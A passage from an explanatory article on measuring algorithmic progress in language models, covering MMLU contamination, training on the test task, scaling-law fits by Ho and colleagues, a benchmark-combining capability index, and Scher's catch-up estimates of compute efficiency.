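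The choice of pair can matter just as much. People write about gpt-oss-20b and Phi-3-mini because they did unusually well for their compute, and a pair whose newer model did poorly can make software seem to get worse. PaLM came out about a week after Chinchilla and used over four times the compute, but scored only 1.8 points more. On the line through the Gopher models, a gain of that size takes about 15% more compute, which would make PaLM almost four times less efficient than Chinchilla. PaLM did poorly for its compute because Google trained it on far too little text for its size.

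Short intervals exaggerate such differences in either direction. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At face value, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year (5¹²). But the two companies had developed their models in parallel, so the month between the launches doesn't measure how long it took to achieve the gain.

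## Checking whether a higher score means greater ability

Calculating a compute-efficiency gain from MMLU scores assumes that two models with the same score are equally capable. But a newer model may be less capable than an older one with the same score. Its training data may include the exam's questions (contamination), or its developer may have trained it on similar questions (training on the test task). It may also have improved at answering exam questions and at little else. Testing on new questions can expose contamination but not practice with the format, because a model that has practised multiple choice will also do well on new multiple-choice questions.

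### Exam questions in the training data

MMLU's questions came from free websites and have been public since 2020, so a developer who trains on web text can include them by accident. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a page in the Llama models' training data that reproduced an MMLU question and its answer almost word for word. Another page contained a question without the options or the correct answer, which would help a model less.

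Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, they found pages with much of the same wording and the correct answer. They estimate that these leaks raised scores by about four points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of leaked questions and a fixed factor of 0.4. The estimate is close to the worst case, in which the models answered every leaked question correctly. They put overall accuracy at 74%, so the models would then have scored 69.8% on the other questions, and the leaks would have added 4.2 points. The search may have missed some leaks, though, and a question on the web isn't necessarily in a model's training data.

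Developers can search their training data for runs of words that also appear in a test, but this method can flag unrelated questions and miss reworded copies. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) notes that two different questions can look like a match because they have the same answer options. Reworded copies that the search misses can still inflate a model's score. In the same paper, models trained on rephrased test questions reached GPT-4's level on MMLU. Some developers now combine several checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

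Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. For example, a model that has seen the exam file should give the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. Some files may have a natural order that causes false alarms, so *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) excludes MMLU files that also gave a positive result for GPT-2, which is older than the exam.

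Another method, from Deng and colleagues, deletes a wrong answer option and prompts the model to restore it. In Reddy and Karmakar's version, the prompt contains the question and the other options, and identifies the correct one. Subject knowledge doesn't reveal which wrong answer the exam's writers chose, so an exact match suggests that the model was trained on the question. Six recent models restored the exact wording between 0% and 21% of the time, averaging 14%.

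Reddy and Karmakar's estimate that the models had memorised about 72% of the questions is far too high. They count a question as memorised if the model recovers half the words of a missing option, or if it fills in a long word missing from the question. A well-read person could often guess that word from context. Even an exact match for a missing option can come from reasoning, because some MMLU questions offer the four combinations of true and false for two statements, and anyone can work out the fourth from the other three. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that models sometimes restored a deleted option even in newly written questions. The three models it tested restored options much more often on existing benchmarks, including part of MMLU-Pro, and that difference is better evidence of contamination than the raw rate.

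### New questions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a new exam, *MMLU-CF*, from 2.7 million multiple-choice questions on public websites. They had GPT-4o rate the questions' difficulty, chose mostly fairly hard ones, and had three language models check them. They reworded the questions, shuffled the options, and in about half of the questions replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They made half of the final 20,000 questions public and kept the other half secret. If a model later does much better on the public half, its training data probably included those questions. In the first tests, almost every model's two scores were within a point of each other.

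GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on MMLU-CF, but memorisation explains only part of this 14.6-point drop. It scored 79.8% on MMLU-CF's new questions before Zhao and colleagues changed them, 8.2 points below its MMLU score. That gap combines any effect of memorisation with the greater difficulty of the new questions. Rewording the questions and shuffling the answer choices lowered the score by 1.9 points, and the "None of the other choices" option lowered it by another 4.5. That option makes a question harder even for a model that has never seen the question. Zhao and colleagues also applied their changes to the original MMLU and say that GPT-4o lost more there, which is better evidence of memorisation than the total drop.

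If every model lost the same number of points, the new exam would just be harder, and comparisons between models would hardly change. An efficiency estimate becomes unreliable if newer models lose more points than older ones.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | 14.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 70.4% | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 68.8% | 17.5 |
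| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.3% | 71.6% | 13.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 70.9% | 57.9% | 13.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.9% | 52.2% | 16.7 |

GPT-4o stayed first, and the five closed models that Zhao and colleagues tested kept their order, but Qwen2.5 72B overtook both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. The two Llama 3 models are the most worrying pair for measuring progress, because the newer one led by 4.3 points on MMLU but had no lead on the new exam. Different prompts may explain part of this, since Llama 3.1 70B reasoned step by step to get its MMLU score, which was almost the same as Llama 3.3's.

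Reddy and Karmakar tried a simpler approach and had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy across their six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. The drop is weak evidence because, with so few questions, each model's score has a margin of error of about ±10 points. GPT-4o scored almost nine points higher on its own rewordings than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the originals, probably because of a fault in the scoring, since it scored 84% on MMLU-Pro.

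### Practice with the test task

A developer can raise a model's MMLU score without using any MMLU questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured this effect by comparing 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The study split them at November 2023 into 34 older and 22 newer models, because around then developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pre-training or choosing the mix of training text by its effect on benchmark scores.

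They then fitted this equation to the MMLU scores:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the chance score of 25%, C is pre-training compute, and c is the value of log C at which scores begin to rise above chance. Above that point, the score rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how many points higher newer models score at the same compute. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

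Next they gave every model the same extra training. This was three passes through about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and through about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. For Llama 2 7B, the multiple-choice training amounted to about 1/22,000 of the text it had already processed. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some that had scored at chance level gained more than ten points. Afterwards the newer models' lead on MMLU was −0.5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and their lead on GSM8K had also vanished.

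Extra training could have hidden a real advantage of the newer models if its settings had suited the older models better. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried five learning rates for each newer model and kept the best, while the older models kept their original rates. The newer models then led by half a point. Moving the date separating older from newer models to September 2023 or January 2024 didn't change the result much either.

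They also recreated the gap deliberately by giving one group of older models extra training on multiple-choice questions. That group scored 8.6 points higher than the same models without the training, and the lead disappeared once both groups had it. A classifier given only compute and MMLU score could tell older from newer models 65% of the time. After the older models had the extra training, its accuracy fell to 52%, close to chance.

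These results don't yet rule out contamination, because a model that had memorised MMLU might also gain little from more practice. So Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format. In a "cloze" test, the prompt contains the question but no list of options. The testing program calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use this format, and newer models had no significant lead on either. When the same tests were rewritten as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Changing MMLU from multiple choice to cloze eliminated their lead.

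Changing the question format removed the newer models' whole lead, which should not have happened if they had memorised MMLU's answers. They were better at multiple choice, but there was no clear evidence that they had more knowledge.

### What remains of the efficiency gain

The newer models' 7.3-point lead is roughly equivalent to doubling the compute. Among the older models, scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and LLaMA-65B, trained with 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, scored 63.6%. A line between these two points rises 24 points for every tenfold increase in compute, or about 7 points for every doubling. The newer models are on average about 11 months younger, so the apparent efficiency gain is 2.2× a year. After equal practice, the central estimate is about 1×, which means no gain.

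That doesn't rule out progress in software. In a second regression, the remaining lead was −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, so a real lead of 1.4 points would fit the data. Practice lets small models rise above chance sooner and makes the line flatter, so 1.4 points could be equivalent to about 1.3× the compute. The average also doesn't show what the best models achieved. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a line through the best scores at each level of compute and measured how far it had moved since November 2023. With equal practice, about a sixth of the improvement on MMLU remained.

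Some progress doesn't show up in this comparison. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B and took slightly less compute to train, even though its developer trained it on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, far above the optimum of about 20. Something else, probably better data, must have made up for that imbalance. The smaller model also needs only about a ninth of the compute per token it processes.

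Practice also inflates a yearly rate less over a longer period, because a developer can learn the format only once. A doubling from practice accounts for the whole apparent gain between Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' two groups. The earlier comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-4 gave a gain of 57× over 2.4 years, or 5.4× a year. If practice accounted for a factor of two, the remaining 28× would still be 4× a year. The correction could be larger for this pair, since the smaller model's training suited the exam, but it would have to be very large to bring the rate close to 1×.

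### How far the gains carry over

Training on the test task isn't cheating, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't treat it as such. Software progress includes better data, so if adding mathematics problems to the training data makes a model better at mathematics, that is progress for anyone who needs mathematics done. This defence works better for GSM8K than for MMLU, because few people need a model that is good at answering four-option multiple-choice questions. Even on GSM8K, the older models caught up after the same training, so their earlier scores had understated how well they could do with a little targeted data.

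Results on other tests show how far the newer models' advantage extends. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran the models on five harder benchmarks, using the extra training they had prepared for MMLU and GSM8K:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before equal practice | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| GPQA (science) | 1.4 | about 0 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | about 0 |
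| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The newer models kept two-thirds of their lead on MMLU-Pro and about four-fifths on MATH. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect their practice material didn't suit these tests well. Most of its multiple-choice questions had four options, for example, while MMLU-Pro's have ten. That is plausible, but the newer models may also have been better at these harder problems.

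Results on MMLU-CF, which uses new questions, are also encouraging. Phi-3-mini, whose developer relied heavily on synthetic data, beat Llama 2 70B by 2.0 points on MMLU and by 5.7 on MMLU-CF, with about one-eleventh of the training compute. Memorised MMLU answers can't explain why the lead is larger on a different exam, but practice with multiple-choice questions could.

In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho discusses models that developers have "bench maxxed", or tuned to score well on tests without a matching improvement in real use. He thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast software progress, because models generalise to some extent, though he wishes he could be more precise. He notes that Ajeya Cotra lowered her estimate of software progress in her forecast of advanced AI partly because of such tuning, and that Tom Davidson used a similar argument.

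Akhtar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) between how often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports and how saturated it was, even though one might expect developers to push hardest on the benchmarks they advertise. This supports Ho only modestly, because most benchmarks in the sample were ones developers often report.

A slight correction seems reasonable for estimates that cover several years and many kinds of tests. It is too small for MMLU comparisons over a year or so, because in the one case where researchers directly measured the effect of practice, giving models equal practice removed the whole average gain.

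### What a multiple-choice exam leaves out

A model that can pick out a fact from four options can't always produce it unaided. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when models in training became able to use facts in different question formats. Once a model could use a fact in one format, it could also use it by the expected time in multiple choice in 72% of cases, in open questions in 50%, and in sentence completion in 32%. An exam that always lists the options may therefore overstate how much a model can recall in ordinary use.

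MMLU also doesn't test long tasks, in which errors add up. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a single mistake at any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 93% of the time finishes the task 23% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time, while the same improvement on an exam would add only six points. Real tasks differ because a model can notice a mistake and fix it, but small improvements in reliability can still matter a great deal.

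MMLU can understate progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose only a little, but models became able to complete much longer tasks in METR's tests. METR's measure is a poor guide to reliability, because it is based on a 50% success rate and people who depend on a model usually need a much higher one.

Newer benchmarks involve tools or conversation, which the standard MMLU exam does not. In Terminal-Bench, a model completes tasks using a computer's command line, and in τ²-bench, it helps airline and retail customers who may reveal what they need only gradually. A model could know every fact in MMLU and still use the wrong command or forget a customer's earlier request. We therefore can't assume that a compute-efficiency gain measured on MMLU holds for such work.

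### Checks for a claimed gain

- Make sure both models had the same prompt and the same chance to reason before answering.
- Test both on new questions of similar difficulty, and see whether the newer model loses more points than the older one.
- Give both models the same practice with the test's format. If their parameters aren't available, use a version of the test without listed options.
- Look for gains on tests that require different skills, especially longer tasks where the model has to use tools.
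- Convert only the remaining lead into compute, and be wary of a yearly rate based on models released less than a year or two apart.

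## Estimating a yearly rate from many models

Researchers collect the training compute, publication date and performance of many models and estimate the trend across all of them, so that the yearly rate depends less on the choice of two models. Three such analyses give central estimates ranging from about 3× to 60× a year.

### A scaling law that improves with time

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 400 language models on WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They took most of the results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They could use only the 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, for which they had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. They then kept at most three models from each paper, so that a team with many similar models would not dominate the trend.

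They adapted the method from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, who had found that better algorithms for image recognition were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. It starts from the scaling law in the Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss can't go below E. The term with N is the extra loss from the model being too small, and the term with D is the extra loss from training on too little text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

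This law describes one fixed method. To add software progress, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow with time:

L = E + A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. N × e^(nt) is the "effective model size", meaning the size a model would have needed at the reference date to do as well. If n is 0.06, a model of a given size does as well each year as a model 6% larger did the year before. The rate d does the same for data. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every

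ln 2 / (n + d) years.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of this equation. They judged each one by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The variant they chose has separate values of A and B for each test. It has no floor, because their data were too noisy to estimate one. This variant explained about 91% of the variation in the losses of the left-out models.

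In that variant, the central values are about 0.06 for n and 0.90 for d. They add up to 0.96, so effective compute grows by e^0.96, or 2.6×, a year, and the required compute halves every 8.7 months. The published median is 8.4 months, which people usually round to eight months or 3× a year.

The fit can't reliably divide the progress between model size and data, although its estimates attribute almost all of it to using data better. Neither n nor d differs significantly from zero by itself. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to resampled data, a high value of one usually came with a low value of the other, so their sum is much better determined than either value. Ho adds in a newsletter for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the progress to model size instead. Even a reliable value of d would combine the effects of cleaner text and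 of algorithms that learn more from the same text.

Two versions of the paper give different intervals for the eight-month figure. The March 2024 version gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or between 5.3× and 1.8× a year. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or between 64× and 1.5× a year.

The intervals differ mainly because the earlier one comes from the preferred equation alone, while the later one pools the results of many equations. In the conference version, the preferred equation gives a median of 6.1 months and an interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, and the pooled results give a median of 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The wider interval represents the uncertainty better, because nobody knows which equation is right.

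As a check, Ho and colleagues also looked for later models that matched a well-known model with less compute. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2, every 6.9 months for Gopher and every 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Those are yearly rates of 4.1×, 3.3× and 1.7×. Their average is close to the main result, but the rate varies by more than a factor of two depending on the model chosen as the target.

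### Why they used text prediction and not exams

MMLU didn't exist before 2020, and the language models of 2012 would have done no better on it than random guessing, so exam scores can't show how fast those early models improved. Researchers had reported results on WikiText and Penn Treebank for years, which gave Ho and colleagues enough models to fit a trend. The papers usually reported perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss, so Ho and colleagues could use the results directly in a scaling law without first working out how exam scores depend on compute.

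Different ways of splitting text into tokens seem to matter little here, because correcting for vocabulary size left the halving time at 8.0 months. Context length may matter more, because newer models can use more of the preceding text to predict the next token, which lowers the loss. Ho and colleagues estimate that this effect could be 10% to 60% as large as the yearly improvement from algorithms. Whether to subtract it is debatable, since models can handle longer texts partly because of better algorithms.

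A year of progress lowered perplexity by about 10%, which the researchers consider too large a drop to be an artefact of changing test procedures. These data can't show what that drop means for someone who uses the model.

### Dividing the gains between compute and algorithms

If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms improved about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues estimate that physical compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute supplied about 58% of that growth. They did not observe the 22,000-fold saving directly, because that would have required a model from 2014 trained with an enormous amount of compute, and nobody had built one.

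They also divided the actual improvement in perplexity between compute and software. Each one's share depends on which improves first, so they used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over both orders. In the earlier example of a test score that rose from 40% to 90%, this method would give compute and software 25 points each.

By this method, more compute and data account for 60% to 95% of the improvement in perplexity, and better algorithms for 5% to 40%. Algorithms account for 41% of the progress from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of the progress from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think the algorithms' share fell because developers began to spend far more on compute, not because innovation slowed. They compared halving times before and after several dates between 2016 and 2020, and progress was never slower after the dividing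 date.

### Laboratories with more compute may have better methods

In this equation, software quality depends only on the date. Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this implies all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. If laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are, the estimated rate will be wrong.

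If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons, but the equation attributes the whole advantage to data and so overstates its effect. Because datasets also grew over the years, the equation then attributes too much of the progress over time to data, and the estimated rate of software progress is too low.

The bias can also go the other way. A laboratory with excellent methods may not bother to collect a huge dataset if it can beat its rivals without one, while its rivals make up for weaker methods with more data. Data then seem less effective than they are, which makes the estimated rate too high.

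To see how large the bias might be, Whitfill simulated losses using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection. He set the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year. The standard procedure gave 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he let the laboratories differ, which he had to guess, so he warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously.

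Whitfill's one piece of real evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. The yearly rate for data is the improvement in loss per year divided by β, the exponent for data. β was about 0.37 in controlled experiments with a fixed method, while Ho and colleagues' value is 0.04. If the true value is nine times larger and nothing else changes, the logarithm of the yearly growth factor is nine times smaller. A rate of 3× a year would then fall to about 1.13×, and software progress would be close to negligible.

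In his newsletter, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. For example, the experiments measured how fast the loss approaches a floor, while Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no floor and so needs a smaller exponent to describe the same flattening curve. Kaplan and colleagues also used an equation without a floor, and their exponent for compute, from a fixed method, is almost the same as Ho and colleagues'.

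Ho and colleagues doubt that the missing floor explains the gap, because adding one hardly changed their exponents. This is weak evidence, though, since their data were barely enough to estimate a floor. They think the range of the data matters more, since about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes. A correction as large as nine therefore seems unlikely. The problem remains, and nobody has measured whether laboratories with better methods use more compute or less.

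### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Text prediction gives a long record but measures little of what recent models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tried to build a similarly long record from benchmark scores, although most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. Its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a different numerical scale and newer data.

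They gave every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. (In this equation, C and D no longer mean compute and data.) The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that turns a logit back into a score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope shows how sharply scores rise around that point. It is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions and high for one whose questions are all about equally hard.

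The two ends of the scale can be joined even if no model took every test. Suppose three models take two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 50% |
| Newer | not tested | 73% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, the older model's capability is also 0, because it scores 50% on that test. The middle model scores 88% on the easy test, and the logit of 88% is 2, so its capability is 2. It scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. The newer model scores 73% on the hard test, and the logit of 73% is 1, so its capability is 2 + 1 = 3. The older and newer models can therefore be compared even though they have no test in common. They are three units apart, and the equation predicts that the newer model would score 95% on the easy test and the older one 12% on the hard test.

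With real data, the slopes are also unknown, and the scores are slightly inconsistent with one another. Ho, Denain and colleagues used a computer to find the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including MMLU. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but every model had scores on at least four benchmarks, so there was enough overlap to connect them.

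The equation fixes only relative positions, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 settles the scale. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year.

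### From capability to efficiency

Neither dates nor compute figures go into the capability scores, so Ho, Denain and colleagues could use those scores to study efficiency without assuming the answer. They described each model with the equation

C = k × ln F + b

where F is its training compute and k is the amount that capability rises with compute when the method stays the same. The remainder, b, is the quality of the model's software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

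Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same methods and data. Three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, had enough data, with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. At that slope, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The central estimate is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

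The result depends greatly on k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. If k is 0.168, closing that gap with compute alone would take about 500 times as much. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that GPT-5 took about three times as much, so software would account for the remaining factor of roughly 170 over 2.4 years, or 8.4× a year. For the same two models, the rate is 5.5× a year if k is 0.20, the slope for Llama 2, and 24× if k is 0.12, the slope for Llama 3.1.

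Ho, Denain and colleagues' results across the three families range from 1× to 50× a year, including statistical error. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope, which gives by far the fastest progress, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

They tried several other methods:

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from the Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| One regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
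| Models at similar capability compared directly | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Slope from all models together | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |

The slope fitted to all models together is probably too steep, which makes the estimated yearly rate too low. Newer models usually have both more compute and better software, so fitting one line through all of them counts some of the software's effect as an effect of compute. This is the same problem as Whitfill's, in the case where compute and good methods go together. The regression includes the release date to separate the two effects, but that is hard when compute and software improve together, because neither varies much independently of the other.

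The direct comparison doesn't use the slope, but it has very little data. The required compute fell 400-fold a year for models with capabilities between 1.2 and 1.5, and tenfold a year for those between 1.4 and 1.7. Real progress is unlikely to differ that much between two overlapping groups of models.

### What one capability number leaves out

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted. They did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A single number can't represent both kinds of strength, so changing the mix of benchmarks can change which model looks more capable. The mix in this study leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, where recent models have improved the most.

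The weights are also partly accidental. If the makers of a benchmark published it as two separate halves, the method would count it twice, even though the questions were the same. The basic equation doesn't account for guessing or faulty questions, both of which affect MMLU scores.

The number is still a useful summary. It predicted METR's task lengths with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 0.62. When Ho, Denain and colleagues left out benchmarks at random, their estimate of yearly improvement at the frontier usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units.

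To check whether developers had inflated the scores by tuning models for popular tests, they also compared capabilities fitted to benchmarks that major developers report with those fitted to benchmarks the same developers ignore. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about as much as the frontier gains in two or three months. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly that large, so the gap isn't clear evidence of tuning. The comparison doesn't rule out tuning for question formats that both groups of benchmarks share.

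### The cheapest model at each level

Aaron Scher took a more direct approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Intelligence Index of the company Artificial Analysis, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For a given score on the index, he listed the first model to reach it and then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through those models shows how fast the minimum compute fell. He repeated this for every fifth point on the index:

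| Index score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |

Scher combined the lines in two ways. The median was 16× a year, and an average of the logarithms, weighted toward the levels he trusted more, came to about 60× a year.

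The line for a score of 45 has a very large effect on that average. It covers only seven months, and its slope of 30,000× a year can't be a real trend. Scher gave it about 12% of the total weight. Without it, the average with the same weights is about 25× a year. The median is therefore the better summary of his results.

That line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, by Epoch AI's estimate. Software hadn't improved that much in a week. One critic argued that catching up with Grok, whose developer had used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods, differs from catching up with the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A single rate calculated from both kinds of catching up doesn't accurately describe either.

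Scher recalculated his figures without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model trained with a great deal of compute. The weighted average fell from about 60× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. So these two models alone don't account for the high rates, but removing them lowered the average by about a quarter, which shows how little data it is based on.

Errors in the compute estimates are probably a greater danger. The method always picks the model with the lowest compute, so it may pick a model only because someone underestimated its compute. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few wrong entries in the database. Scher corrected the ones he found, but smaller such errors would still make progress look faster than it is.

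The index is biased against older models. It includes recent tests of tool use, on which older models do badly partly because nobody was training models for such tasks in early 2023. Scher also used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, while his compute figures generally cover only pre-training. Some of the apparent reduction in training compute therefore comes from inference compute and post-training that he didn't count.

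He kept distilled models and models trained on synthetic data. He argues that anyone trying to catch up can use existing models as teachers, so a rate of catch-up progress should include the gains from doing so. This is reasonable for catch-up, but it makes the rate a poor guide to frontier progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who were interested in the frontier, left known distilled models out of their main estimate, although including them lowered the estimate only from 6× to 5×.

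Comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives Scher's result some support. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. That works out to a 40× reduction in training compute per year. But the newer model, unlike the older one, reasoned before answering, and it generated so many more tokens that it cost more to use.

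Scher himself expected about 20× over the following year rather than 60×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The critic's forecast for a similar target implied about 13×. Scher and the critic disagreed much less about the likely rate than about whether this method can measure it.

### Why the estimates differ

The table includes Anson Ho's own best guess, from February 2026, in which he tried to account for all training compute, including post-training.

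| Source | Period | Measure of capability | Stage of training | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on two text collections | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 2023–2025 | Combined score from 38 benchmarks | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis index | Mostly pre-training compute, but gains from all stages | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80%, around his own guess of 20×) |
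| Ho's newsletter | Early 2026 | Judgement from several sources | All stages | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and exclude post-training, which has since become much more important. The newer benchmark scores include the gains from post-training, but developers rarely disclose how much compute it took. An analyst who counts all the gains but only part of the compute will overstate how much compute algorithmic progress has saved. Estimates made specifically for post-training have other problems. Progress may also have sped up, but comparing 3× with 16× can't show that when the measures differ so much.

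The estimated rate also depends on the choice of models. Scher follows the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, while Ho, Denain and colleagues' main method follows the most capable models. When they instead followed the models with the best software for their compute, their estimate rose from 6× to 9× a year. Picking the most efficient models is likely to give a faster rate, partly because some of them look efficient only through luck or a mistaken compute estimate.

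Even with perfect data, algorithmic progress could be defined in more than one way. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), a post on Ho's website, discusses whether to count the extra compute that old methods need to match new ones or the compute that new methods save when they match old ones. The two measures are equal only if the methods' curves of score against the logarithm of compute are parallel. Suppose an old method gains one point for every tenfold increase in compute and a new one gains two, and both start from zero at 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the old method reaches two points and the new one four. The old method would need 100 times as much compute to reach four points, so the gain is 100× by the first measure. The new method could reach two points with a tenth of the compute, so the gain is only 10× by the second.

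The intervals in the table measure different kinds of uncertainty, so their widths aren't comparable. Some describe statistical noise, one shows the spread between model families, and two are personal judgements. A narrow interval may only mean that the analyst relied on one equation. The regression by Ho, Denain and colleagues has an interval of 7× to 40×, which excludes their own main estimate of 6×.

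Ho is somewhat reassured that different approaches all suggest rates of several times a year. His newsletter also lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the approaches were independent, but both benchmark analyses rely on Epoch AI's compute figures, and none of the approaches fully avoids the problem that developers with better methods may choose different amounts of compute. For the true rate to be near 1×, all the approaches would have to share an error. Whitfill's objection shows how that could happen, but doesn't show that it did.

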